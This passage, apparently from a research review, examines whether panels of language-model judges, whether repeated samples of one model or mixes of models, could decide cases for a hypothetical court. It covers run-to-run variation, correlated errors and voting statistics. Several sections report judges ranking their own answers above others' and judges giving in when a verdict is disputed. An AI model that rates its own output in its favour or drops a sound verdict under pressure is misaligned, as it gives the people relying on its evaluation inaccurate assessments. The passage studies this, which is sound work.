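Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it, although in theory it makes a model give the same reply to the same prompt every time. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at zero, the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The verdicts on one pair still split evenly.

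*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured on a larger scale how often a judge's verdict changes between runs. Four judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, each ran ten times on the same material at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of comparisons to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and material. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5%. The changes occurred in a minority of comparisons that were close, where the verdict changed about 40% of the time.

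For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ten runs still produced the same winners overall, because the changes cancelled out over hundreds of comparisons. This would not help a court, which decides one case at a time. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from the servers, for example from tiny rounding differences when they process many users' requests together, but did not test this. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, so other providers' systems may behave differently.

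In an early trial from the same study, software failed to extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text replies. Ayyagari then required every judge to fill in a field that accepted only "A", "B" or "tie". A court that did the same would need its rule for unreadable votes much less often.

### Changes that more votes do not average out

A panel of repeated samples from one model averages over the randomness in sampling each reply. Anything that stays the same across votes, including the wording of the prompt, affects every vote in the same way.

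Yagubyan tested the effect of prompt wording on ten of the pairs. One prompt told the model that it was an impartial judge. The other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. Each judge voted 20 times on each pair under each prompt, and the majority verdict differed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two batches of 20 votes on a nearly even question can produce different majorities even under the same prompt. Yagubyan reports no same-prompt comparison. Even so, a court that took all nine votes under one prompt could not tell whether its ruling depended on the wording. Dividing the votes among several wordings drafted in advance would expose such a ruling as a split vote.

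The same approach works for the order of the arguments. If the claimant's argument comes first in all nine prompts and the model tends to favour whichever side it reads first, the panel may be unanimous for that reason alone. If the order alternates, this tendency favours the claimant in only some of the votes.

Repeated sampling also doesn't show whether a judge will keep its verdict when challenged. *Jagged Judges*, a 2026 preprint, tests single challenges and sustained pressure over several turns, and reports that model judges often reverse a verdict when someone disputes it. Its results suggest that a judge may give the same verdict nine times in a row and still abandon it when a party objects. A court that let parties respond to a draft ruling would need to test for this separately.

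### Judges whose samples hardly vary

Voting can improve accuracy only to the extent that a judge's samples differ. Yang and colleagues built one-model panels in which the samples often barely differed. They tested these panels on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead a judge, for example by making the worse answer look more polished. Panels of Alibaba's Qwen3 models had error correlations between 0.944 and 0.972.

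Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of these judges, was right on 46.3% of comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a gain of about eight comparisons out of 419. Its accuracy with one vote was below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers, so under Condorcet's assumptions voting would have made it worse. Voting made almost no difference because the samples were nearly identical.

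MiniMax models varied more from sample to sample, with correlations of 0.664 to 0.706, so voting can remove slightly more random error. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.68 predicts that a majority vote of three samples will be right 70.5% of the time, and that adding more samples will not raise this above 70.9%.

A small experiment with a much stronger model gave a similar result. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 172 multiple-choice questions about short video clips, three times each. The questions concern things a clip implies but does not show, such as what a character is looking at off-screen. The three runs scored 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2%, and their majority vote scored 77.4%, slightly below the average of the three.

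Saluru attributes the result to the model making the same misreading in at least two of the three runs, such as counting one person twice across two camera shots, so that the vote kept the error. This fits the argument that voting returns the model's most frequent answer. But the vote and an ordinary single call differed by only 1.2 points, about two questions out of 172, and the three runs differed from one another by more than that. The result is therefore stronger evidence that voting did not help than that it did harm.

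### Hard questions, where most cases get worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of majority voting on each question separately, comparing the chance that a single sample is right with the chance that a majority vote of 64 is right. The study used all 198 questions of the hardest GPQA set and two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7.

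| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowers the chance of a right answer | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy with one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy with 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average because the gains were larger than the losses. When the right answer is not the most frequent one, it has less than half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy by at most that share. When it is the most frequent, voting can raise accuracy from a modest level to nearly 100%, especially if the wrong samples are spread over three options. The largest losses were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points.

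The two figures are useful for different decisions. Someone who wants to answer as many of the 198 questions correctly as possible should vote. But the average rises even though, on more than half of the questions, a right answer that came up occasionally without voting comes up less often or never with it. On a court, a model that sometimes identifies the better argument would be outvoted by its own other samples in those cases.

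To avoid finding a pattern by chance, Bahuguna drew the hypotheses from 47 of the questions and fixed the predictions before testing them on the other 151. The finding on the share of questions made worse replicated on those 151, at 60.3% and 65.6%. Qwen's gain in average accuracy did not replicate, as one sample and 64 votes both scored 31.8%. A workshop accepted the first version of the paper after review, but the reviewers did not see the later additions and corrections.

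Voting probably does less harm with better judges. Both models are weak at this material, and Llama's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In the worked example above, where the judge is right 75% of the time, voting worsens the results on only 15 of the 100 questions. The number of such cases in a real court would depend on the model and the cases, and nobody can count them without reference answers.

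One remedy is to vote only on questions where voting helps. Bahuguna estimates that knowing exactly which questions those are could raise accuracy by roughly 10 to 14 points over a single sample. To approach this without reference answers, Bahuguna drew eight samples, accepted the most frequent answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64. Accuracy was within 0.2 points of taking a vote of 64 on every question, with about a third fewer samples. The rule therefore uses fewer samples on easy questions, but it did not identify the questions on which the majority was wrong.

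Bahuguna recorded how much more probable the chosen option was than its nearest rival when the model wrote its answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the ratio was typically more than 700 million to one. By then the model had finished its reasoning, which almost completely determined the answer. Giving less weight to uncertain votes therefore can't improve a panel's verdict, because hardly any votes are uncertain by this measure.

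### What changes when the model reasons at length

Developers now train many models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a court would very likely use one. These models differ from older ones in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate how reasoning affects voting. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) instead tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be turned on or off while everything else about the model stays the same. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five sets of questions.

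The measure of interest is the chance that two wrong samples on the same problem give the same wrong answer. If $n$ of the samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, with four choosing option B and two choosing option C. Then $C$ is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. If all six chose B, it would be 1. Averaged over problems with at least two wrong samples, it was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Six of them are:

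| Questions | Model size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers (MATH-500) | 8 billion | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| | 32 billion | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Science, four options (GPQA) | 8 billion | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | 32 billion | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| General knowledge, ten options (MMLU-Pro) | 8 billion | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| | 32 billion | 0.59 | 0.77 |

A model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong, and the ones it still gets wrong may be of a different kind. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Reasoning still raised the figure in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

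On the mathematics set, voting over eight samples instead of one removed 25.0% of the errors made by four models with reasoning and 24.9% of those made by four models without it. The models with reasoning gained fewer points, 1.1 compared with 3.5, because they had far fewer errors to correct. On the other four sets of questions, voting removed a larger share of errors for the models with reasoning, 16.3% compared with 9.1%, although one would expect voting to help less when wrong answers coincide more.

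Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning has two effects on voting that roughly cancel. Wrong answers coincide more often, which makes them harder to outvote, but there are fewer problems on which most samples are wrong. Turning on reasoning in the two Qwen3 models reduced the share of problems with fewer than half of the samples right from 36.9% to 13.6%. Within that smaller group, voting seemed to produce the right answer on fewer problems, but there were too few of them to be sure.

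On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, with or without reasoning. The first effect therefore cannot make a one-model panel worse when the court decides whether a rule breaches its founding text. The panel's performance there depends on how often the reasoning leads to the right answer. The concentration of errors would matter for questions with more possible outcomes, such as which of several remedies to order.

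Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by weighting each sample according to signs of confidence, such as its length or the probability the model gave to its answer. None of 280 combinations of method, model and question set beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off but a sign of error with reasoning on.

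### Strong agreement on wrong answers

People are tempted to infer a panel's accuracy from its split because they can see the split but usually not the accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how reliably agreement among one model's samples indicates correctness. The data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 265,000 samples in total from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question, on GPQA and AIME.

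Agreement and correctness were linked in every setting, but loosely. The strength of the link ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that ranking questions by agreement would rank them perfectly by correctness. It was weakest for the largest model. In 77% of cases on GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate overall (52%, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1).

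An eight-to-one vote among nine samples from a judge like this would look settled but might be no better than a coin toss. Even the good judge in the worked example is right in only 61% of its seven-to-two verdicts, because about a third of them come from misleading questions, where its samples tend to agree on the wrong answer. Its unanimous verdicts are right 95% of the time because most of them come from easy questions. Unanimous verdicts would be less reliable on harder material, which has few easy questions.

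Althoubi reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the order of the options. This suggests that some of the agreement came from the model favouring an option for its position in the list, regardless of its content. Asking the smaller model to reason step by step reduced its error rate from 39% to 28% when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with one fixed prompt and recorded versions, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but GPT-4.1's samples reached 80% agreement on 81% of them, compared with 63% for GPT-4.1 mini. This confirms GPT-4.1's excess confidence, though the repeat was too small to confirm that agreement is a poorer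 guide to correctness in the larger model.

On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's study, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who sampled it. An average of two or three participants sampled it per question, each with their own wording. Yagubyan found that rewording can change a verdict when the judge is close to evenly split. Ding's results suggest that it often leaves a firmly wrong answer in place, so a one-model panel that spreads its votes over several prompts would still miss many of these errors.

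Agreement is a better guide to correctness when a question has many possible answers, because samples then rarely agree by accident. In Althoubi's experiments with open-answer mathematics, when a problem the 8-billion-parameter model solved was paired with one it failed, the solved problem showed more agreement over 90% of the time, with reasoning on or off. In Ding's data, the link between agreement and correctness was stronger on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA, which has four. On a yes-or-no ruling, at least five of nine votes must agree whatever the model does, and nine tosses of a fair coin split seven to two or wider 18% of the time.

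## Panels of different models against one strong judge

Taking more samples from one model doesn't remove its consistent errors, so the obvious next step is to add other models. The best-known evidence that this works is a 2024 study in which a panel of three small models outperformed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Later studies with newer models have mostly found smaller gains or none. Much of the difference comes from which single judge each study used for comparison.

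### Three small models against GPT-4

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, wrote at a time when most people who wanted a model judge used GPT-4. They worked at Cohere, a company that develops language models. Their panel had three members from three developers: Cohere's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4 and with human opinion in three settings, which together used six datasets:

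- **Questions that need one search.** A model answers a question using passages from Wikipedia, and the judge decides whether the answer matches a reference answer. The datasets were Natural Questions (real search-engine queries), TriviaQA and HotpotQA.
- **Questions that need several searches.** The judge has the same job, but the model must look up several facts in turn. The datasets were Bamboogle and another version of HotpotQA.
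- **Chatbot Arena Hard.** The judge compares a model's reply to a difficult user request with a baseline reply from a version of GPT-4. There is no reference answer.

In the first two settings the panel took a majority vote, since each judge answered only "correct" or "incorrect". On Chatbot Arena Hard the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, and the panel averaged them because often no score had a majority among the three judges.

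Cohere's annotators labelled between 316 and 784 answers for each question-answering dataset. Verga and colleagues then measured each judge's agreement with these labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a judge and an annotator each call 70% of answers correct. They would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.76. A kappa of 0.63 would correspond to about 84% agreement.

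On Chatbot Arena Hard, Verga and colleagues ranked nine models by each judge's scores and compared each ranking with the one from human users' votes. The last row of the table gives Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The "average member" column gives the mean of the three members' separate figures.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Average member | Best member | Panel |
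|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | not given | 0.854 | 0.886 | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle | not given | 0.876 | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Chatbot Arena Hard (tau) | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.730 | 0.778 |

The panel also cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. Its three members together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The panel was cheaper because its members were small models. A panel of three of the strongest current models would cost roughly three times as much as using one of them alone.

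Verga and colleagues also wanted to reduce judges' tendency to favour models from their own family. On Chatbot Arena Hard, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human users ranked it fourth. On Bamboogle, models received their most inflated scores when judging themselves. The panel's scores stayed closer to the human ones, and its deviations from them had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge.

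### Whether GPT-4 was a strong comparator

GPT-4 was the most powerful judge in the study, but it agreed with humans the least of the four models on three of the four datasets for which the paper reports GPT-4's agreement. On Natural Questions, its agreement was lower than the 0.651 reached by a simple program that checks whether the reference answer appears in the reply.

Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 used its own knowledge instead of comparing the reply with the reference. They tried six prompts on Natural Questions, and GPT-4's kappa ranged from 0.518 to 0.725, with the highest from a prompt that told it not to overthink. They had chosen the standard prompt because it gave the best average agreement across all the judges, so it did not necessarily suit GPT-4.

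The panel did worse with the prompt that suited GPT-4. GPT-3.5's kappa fell to 0.509, and the panel's fell to 0.699, below GPT-4's 0.725. When GPT-4 and the panel each use their better prompt, the panel leads by 0.763 to 0.725, but Haiku alone reaches 0.757, so most of the panel's advantage on this dataset comes from Haiku outperforming GPT-4. The drop to 0.699 also shows how much one failing member can lower the kappa of a panel of three.

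The result on Chatbot Arena Hard looks better for the panel, which beat all its members, but it rests on only the 36 pairs that nine models make. GPT-4 put 30 of those pairs in the same order as the human users did (a tau of 0.667), and the panel did so for 32 (a tau of 0.778). Chatbot Arena Hard was also the only dataset without reference answers, and so the closest to what a court does. On the other five, the judge mostly had to recognise the same answer in different words.

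### The average member and the best member

The paper's abstract says that the panel outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. The agreement tables support this for only four, because the tables for the other two have no GPT-4 column. Kohli inaccurately writes that the study compared panels with the average individual judge. The tables list GPT-4 and each panel member separately and contain no average.

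Kohli's underlying point still holds. The panel agreed with the annotators more than its average member did on all six datasets, but more than its best member on only three. On the other three, one small model alone did slightly better than the panel. Kohli's own panel of nine judges trailed its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two of three datasets and led by 0.2 points on the third.

In the Cohere study, the best panel member was Haiku on three datasets, Command R on two and GPT-3.5 on one, so comparing the panel with its best member relies on hindsight. Choosing the highest of several measured scores also favours whichever judge was lucky on that sample. Someone who chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its accuracy on one of Kohli's sets of sentence pairs would have got 68.3% accuracy on another, where the panel got 72.0%.

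The same uncertainty affects stronger models. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the physicians on two tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on another. GPT-5 gave the highest scores of the three strongest judges on one set of cases, yet it scored another set 15 points lower than the physicians did.

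The fair comparison for a panel is with the single model that its designers would have chosen as judge, given the evidence they had. That model is probably better than the panel's average member and worse than its best. A panel protects against choosing a bad judge, but it sometimes outvotes its best member when that member is right.

### Self-preference

Self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to favour its own output, is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be correct. The newest measurement, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. It used 620 questions that practising physicians in the United States had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered every question.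 The same models then ranked the eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order without saying which model wrote them.

The measure compares the rank that a judge gives to its own answer with the average rank that the other seven judges give to the same answer. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to the answer of model $j$, the self-preference of model $j$ on a question is

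$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

If the other judges put an answer fifth on average and its own model puts it third, $D_j$ is 2.

| Model | Average rank of its answers, all eight judges | Places by which it ranked its own answers higher than the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
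| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers at 1.7 on average, and the other judges put them at 4.7. Sol could be right and the others wrong, and the physicians had not finished checking the rankings. But the eight judges cannot all be right about their own answers, because ranks one to eight average 4.5 and the judges placed their own answers at 3.4 on average.

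Hiding the authors' names did almost nothing to reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every author named, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt also changed little. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses. In simulated doctor-patient conversations, self-preference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

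Other researchers have found much less self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier studies mistook uncertainty for bias. When a judge can hardly tell two answers apart, its votes may lean one way for reasons unrelated to which model wrote the answers. The paper estimates this lean from comparisons that do not include the judge's own answer. In reproductions of four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

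Uncertainty could explain part of the self-preference measured for the weakest writers in the table. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges place a Qwen model's answers near the bottom, so a Qwen model that ranked at random would appear to prefer its own answers strongly. Claude Opus 5 would appear to underrate its own, which the others place at about 2. Random ranking therefore cannot explain why Opus and GPT-5.6 Terra favour their own answers.

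Two clinical studies found no clear self-preference. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* tested its three strongest judges on four tasks. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), judges scored diagnoses by models from their own developer at most 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Those judges had an expert diagnosis to compare each answer with, which leaves less room for personal preference, whereas Ansari and colleagues gave their judges no reference answers.

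Detailed criteria alone may not prevent judges from favoring their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges applied a written list of criteria, and the bias was stronger when a judge correctly identified an output as its own. Arguments about a founding text have no reference answer, so a court should expect conditions closer to those of Ansari and colleagues.

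### How a mixed panel dilutes self-preference

Self-preference could affect a court when a party uses a language model to write its brief and the same model sits on the panel. Every vote would share that bias if the panel used only that model, but only some would in a mixed panel. When Ansari and colleagues averaged the rankings from all eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference of 2.94 places for its own answers improved their average rank by only 0.37 places.

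A majority vote dilutes a lean in a different way, because one vote changes the result only when the others are nearly balanced. Suppose nine members judge a very close case. Some always side with the brief that their own model wrote, and each of the others is equally likely to choose either side, independently of the rest.

| Members that always favour the brief | Chance that the brief wins |
|---|---|
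| 0 of 9 | 50% |
| 1 of 9 | 64% |
| 2 of 9 | 77% |
| 3 of 9 | 89% |
| 9 of 9 | 100% |

The lean is weaker in a mixed panel, but a brief with one guaranteed vote still has an advantage. The example exaggerates by treating the lean as absolute, and the effect would be smaller if one side clearly had the better argument.

Models from the same developer may share a bias. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, and they caution that their analysis cannot separate self-preference from family preference. Taken at face value, the figures of 1.22 and 1.27 together imply that a judge ranked its sibling's answers about 1.2 places higher than judges from other families did, and its own about 1.4 places higher. A panel meant to limit self-preference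 should therefore count its judges by developer as well as by model.

A panel cannot average out a preference that all its members share. In the same study, an answer twice as long as another tended to rank 1.3 places higher. Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some judges still gave long medical answers high scores after researchers paired the answers with unrelated questions. A party that files a longer brief might therefore gain votes from every member of the panel, even if the models come from different developers.

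### Newer panels against their best members

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report results for both a panel and its individual members. Of these, *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to the Cohere study's use of small models. It tested 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters each. The judges were given the reference answers and decided whether answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct.

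Laddha and colleagues found that their best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right in 89.55% of 64,824 judgments. They formed every possible panel of three from the five best judges, but majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 judgments, which is within the margin of error. When three judges criticised one another's verdicts and voted again, accuracy fell in every set-up tested.

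Rouillard and colleagues tested a stronger panel, made up of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on harder material. The panel scored diagnoses for 300 real cases from South African public hospitals against the diagnoses of panels of two physicians. The most serious error was to score a diagnosis as fairly safe when the physicians considered it dangerous. The panel of models made this error in 4.2% of the dangerous cases, compared with 3.2% for o3 alone, 5.3% for Opus and 7.4% for Gemini.

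These rates amount to three to seven errors among about 95 dangerous diagnoses, so o3 and the panel differ by one case. The panel was better than two of its members and about as good as the third. At least one member made each of eight errors, and a majority of members made five of them, which a vote cannot correct. A second group of physicians missed 16.7% of the dangerous cases, but they rescored only 30 diagnoses, so that rate comes from only a few cases.

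All three models also scored more strictly than the physicians, so their average was stricter too. Rouillard and colleagues corrected for this with a separate adjustment fitted to several hundred human scores. The companion study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), tried the median instead of the mean and found no clear advantage, because the three models agreed so closely.

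A panel can do worse than its average member when some members are poor. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model judges and medical specialists ranked the same AI models by their answers to clinical questions. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. The mean of these figures is 0.18, but an ensemble of models reached only −0.067, so pooling did not correct for one judge's self-preference here.

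*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the widest of these comparisons, covering nine datasets with human ratings, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and dialogues. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three fast, cheap models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek 5,003 judgments to make, and added two "decision models", which choose between fixed options without writing any text. They also repeated the test with judges that read a whole list of criteria at once, with more reasoning, and with more expensive models.

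Rao and Callison-Burch then pooled the recorded verdicts by taking the median. No median panel clearly beat the most accurate judge in any of these conditions, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference never lay wholly above zero. Small gains remain possible, and the most accurate judge was identified only in hindsight.

The results for individual judges show one reason. On the essays, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same grade as the human raters 29.8% of the time, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models did so 14.1% and 15.0% of the time. All three were stricter than the raters, so taking the median would usually move Gemini's grade towards those of the two less accurate models.

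### Panels that beat every member

Two studies did find a panel that outperformed all its members. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used ten model judges to check whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts. The panel agreed with the majority view of seven physicians substantially more than any single judge did. Its kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled data for online shops, had 21 members, but their errors overlapped so much that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

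Both panels were large, and both tasks consisted of small factual decisions. In such tasks, one judge may miss a detail that most of the others notice, and voting corrects that kind of error. A court's work less clearly consists of such decisions. Checking whether a document contains a certain clause is one, but deciding what the clause requires is not.

Another way to beat a panel's best member is to choose a different panel for each case. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with ten model judges and a set of texts that human experts had already scored. For each judge, they trained a small program to predict, from features such as a text's length and complexity, whether that judge's score would be close to the experts'. For each new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and gives the more reliable ones more weight.

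On one task, judging whether an answer stayed faithful to its source documents, this system reached a tau of 0.68 with the human scores. The best single judge reached 0.63, and a plain average of all ten reached only 0.58. On a second task, judging whether an answer was complete, Li and colleagues give results for three datasets separately:

| Dataset | Best single judge | Average of all ten | Panel chosen for each text |
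|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| ASQA | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| QASPER | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The plain average trailed the best single judge on all three. Choosing the panel for each text produced a large gain on ASQA and almost none on QASPER, where results varied by about 0.08 between repeated runs. The method also needs human scores to learn from, and when Li and colleagues applied it to subjects outside its training data, only some of what it had learned carried over. A new court would have no scored rulings on its founding text to train such a system on.

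## Different models or more samples at the same number of votes

Four votes can come from four different models or from four samples of the best one. Most of the panels described so far were compared with a single run of a single judge, so those comparisons don't show whether extra samples from that judge would have done as well. A few experiments compare mixed panels with repeated sampling, and their results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from which model was sampled repeatedly.

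### Choosing among twelve answers from one model

The strongest evidence for using different models comes from Liu, a single-author preprint. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote twelve answers to every question in seven question sets, and Liu compared four ways of selecting one of the twelve:

- Self-consistency returns the most frequent of the twelve answers.
- Agreement across models asks DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 to solve the question once each, without seeing the twelve answers. It returns the candidate that matches the most of their answers, and frequency among the twelve breaks ties.
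- Self-scoring has Qwen3-235B rate each of its own answers from 0 to 10 and returns the one with the highest rating.
- The oracle returns a right answer whenever the twelve include one. It needs the reference answers, so it only marks the upper limit.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 96, and Qwen answers 112 in seven samples, 96 in three and something else in two. Self-consistency returns 112. If DeepSeek and Claude answer 96 and Kimi answers 204, agreement across models returns 96.

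| Question set | Questions | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Agreement across models | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
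| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME-2024, agreement across models selected the right answer whenever it appeared among the twelve samples. The 20-point gain is only six problems out of 30, so its size is uncertain, but a problem-by-problem comparison suggests it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The gain on the next year's competition was two problems. The 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench is better evidence because it is based on 674 problems. The gain on GPQA was about five questions and is not statistically significant.

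When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the twelve answers instead, agreement across models again gained 20 points on AIME-2024, from 63.3% to 83.3%. It gained nothing on AIME-2025 and 6.6 points on GPQA, and this time the GPQA gain was significant. Agreement across models also did at least as well as four models that other researchers had trained to score solutions. On MATH-500 it reached 96.6%, compared with 92.8% to 95.6% for the trained scorers.

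Self-scoring was the weakest method, and never beat self-consistency by more than a tenth of a point. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that self-scoring also did poorly in smaller models, which drew eight samples and picked the one they rated best. In all six settings, this scored 2.4 to 14.1 points below a majority vote using the same amount of generated text, though only three of the differences were statistically significant. The gap narrowed as the models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so it may be smaller for the much larger models that a court would use.

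### Four models against 32 samples

Liu also let the panel answer directly instead of choosing from Qwen's twelve answers. On AIME-2024, four models with one answer each (the three solvers plus Qwen) solved 21 problems (70.0%). Qwen alone, with a majority vote over 32 samples, solved 13 (43.3%), and its accuracy had stopped improving after about eight samples.

Qwen was a poor comparator, however. A majority vote over twelve DeepSeek-V3.2 samples solves 19 of the 30 problems, which reduces the panel's lead from eight problems to two. Removing Qwen from the panel raised its accuracy to 77%. Replacing DeepSeek and Kimi-K2.5 with two stronger reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, raised it to 90%. Better members therefore added 20 points, more than mixing models added in any of Liu's matched tests.

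The matched tests are the fairest of these comparisons because both kinds of panel had the same number of votes and the same average accuracy per vote. Liu sampled each of the four models several times, took a majority vote for each model and averaged the four results. The mixed panels drew their members from the same four models and took one answer from each member. On AIME-2024 the mixed panels were ahead by 13.3 points with two votes, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME-2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

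These results show that mixing models can help even when it doesn't improve the average member. They don't show that a mixed panel beats repeated sampling from its best member, because the one-model figure averages four models of different strength.

### How far the errors overlap

Liu attributes the gains to lower error correlation, and measured it for three kinds of panel:

| Question set | Samples from one model | Qwen models of three sizes | Models from different developers |
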